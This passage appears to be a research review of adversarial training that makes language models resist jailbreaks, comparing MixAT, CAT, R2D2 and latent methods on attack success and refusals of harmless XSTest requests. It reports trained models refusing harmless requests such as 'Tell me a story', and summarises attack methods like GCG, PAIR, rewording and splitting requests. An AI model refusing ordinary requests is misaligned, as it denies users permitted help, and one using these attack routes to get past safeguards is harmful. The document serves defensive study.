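*MixAT* retested the published models with seven kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests. For Zephyr-7B, CAT had reduced the success rate of GCG from 85% to 5%. It had reduced the success rate of PAP, which rewords the request, only from 87.5% to 40%. Embedding attacks stay close to the original wording, so a thorough rewording probably moves the prompt well outside the region they cover.

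The retest also reversed an earlier result. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and 10% against the CAT model. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both tests used the same base model and training methods, and each used 40 requests from HarmBench, though not necessarily the same 40. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Differences in the attack settings or the judge could explain it, but the published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

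*MixAT* introduces a method that rewords about half of the harmful requests and then runs the embedding attack on top. The rewording takes little compute, and the embedding attack searches around the reworded request. The table shows the results for three base models. In the third column, a request counts as broken if any of the seven attacks succeeds, the same rule that AutoAttack uses. The last column gives the share of requests that the model answers in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal models that refuse too much.

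| Base model | Training | Broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 100% | 98.8% |
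| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% |

The 15% result comes from only 40 requests, so its 95% interval is about ±11 points, but the advantage over CAT is far larger than that. An attack also counts as successful if any of seven attempts succeeds, which gives the judge more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success, so the true success rates may be lower.

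Training a Zephyr-7B model cost an estimated $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and $11 with MixAT. MixAT cost less than CAT because it stopped after 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about 50% longer. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training mix halved the share of broken requests to 7.5%, but raised the cost from about $11 to $80 on the same hardware. Generating all the attacks in advance on the untrained model raised the share of broken requests on Llama 3 8B from 25% to 52.5%, because the attacks went out of date as the model changed, as they do for images.

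#### Refusals of harmless requests

Every method in the table made the model refuse many more harmless requests. XSTest overstates how often this would happen in everyday use, because its requests resemble harmful ones. The MixAT version of Llama 3 8B answered 85% of 40 simpler harmless requests, compared with 40% of those in XSTest. Refusing 15% of simple requests would still be a serious fault in a product.

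Some standard tests of usefulness miss this loss. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that multiple-choice benchmarks often leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, so a model can score well on them and still refuse harmless requests in an actual chat. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands, rather than because they asked for harmful content.

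#### Attacks on internal activations

Latent adversarial training changes the model's hidden-layer activations instead of its embeddings. It also avoids the search over tokens, but has similar weaknesses. In the *MixAT* tests, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to a published Llama 3 8B model trained this way, and the model answered 63.6% of XSTest. The researchers could not reproduce this result with the public training code. At least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests to their version, which answered 84.4% of XSTest.

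### Newer training methods

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, observe that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings and translations. They attribute this to training requests that cover too little of what people might write. They use a diffusion language model to generate varied requests, then run embedding attacks on those requests. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

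*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why training on altered embeddings would help a model resist text attacks. It analyzes a simplified, linear version of a language model that solves regression problems, so it can suggest an explanation for real models but not prove one. The researchers also tested an improved method on six real models against six attacks.

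Other work further reduces the computing resources needed. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains fewer weights and runs the attack on a smaller substitute model. Its experiments cover language models that classify text, so they don't show whether the method saves as much for models that write long answers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) also reduces memory use, and one of its three main measures is refusals of harmless requests.

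*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies a weakness in how researchers test such models. A model can learn to start every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, which makes it look perfectly safe in an ordinary test, but under attack it may still begin to comply a few tokens later. A judge that sees only the first sentence would miss this, so the response needs to be long enough to show what follows the refusal.

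### Whether the field can measure its progress

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defences for language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. Robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved even though the problem is clearly defined, and every part of the problem is harder for language models. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and automated searches often find weaker attacks than people do. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test. The results for R2D2 and CAT conflict even though those models were public and fixed, which supports the complaint about evaluation.

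Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. Another is that language models make the task easier, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the prompt. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never write. They accept that layers of filters around a model protect users, but warn that such systems are hard for outsiders to test.

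The strongest objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, so that researchers can compare results properly.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest a less demanding goal than perfect robustness: making attacks require too much compute to be worthwhile. Progress towards that goal depends on the successful attack that needs the least compute. Of the three attacks on Qwen3 4B, that was JailBroken, and after the extra safety training in SafeRL it needed only 16% more compute to succeed on half the requests.
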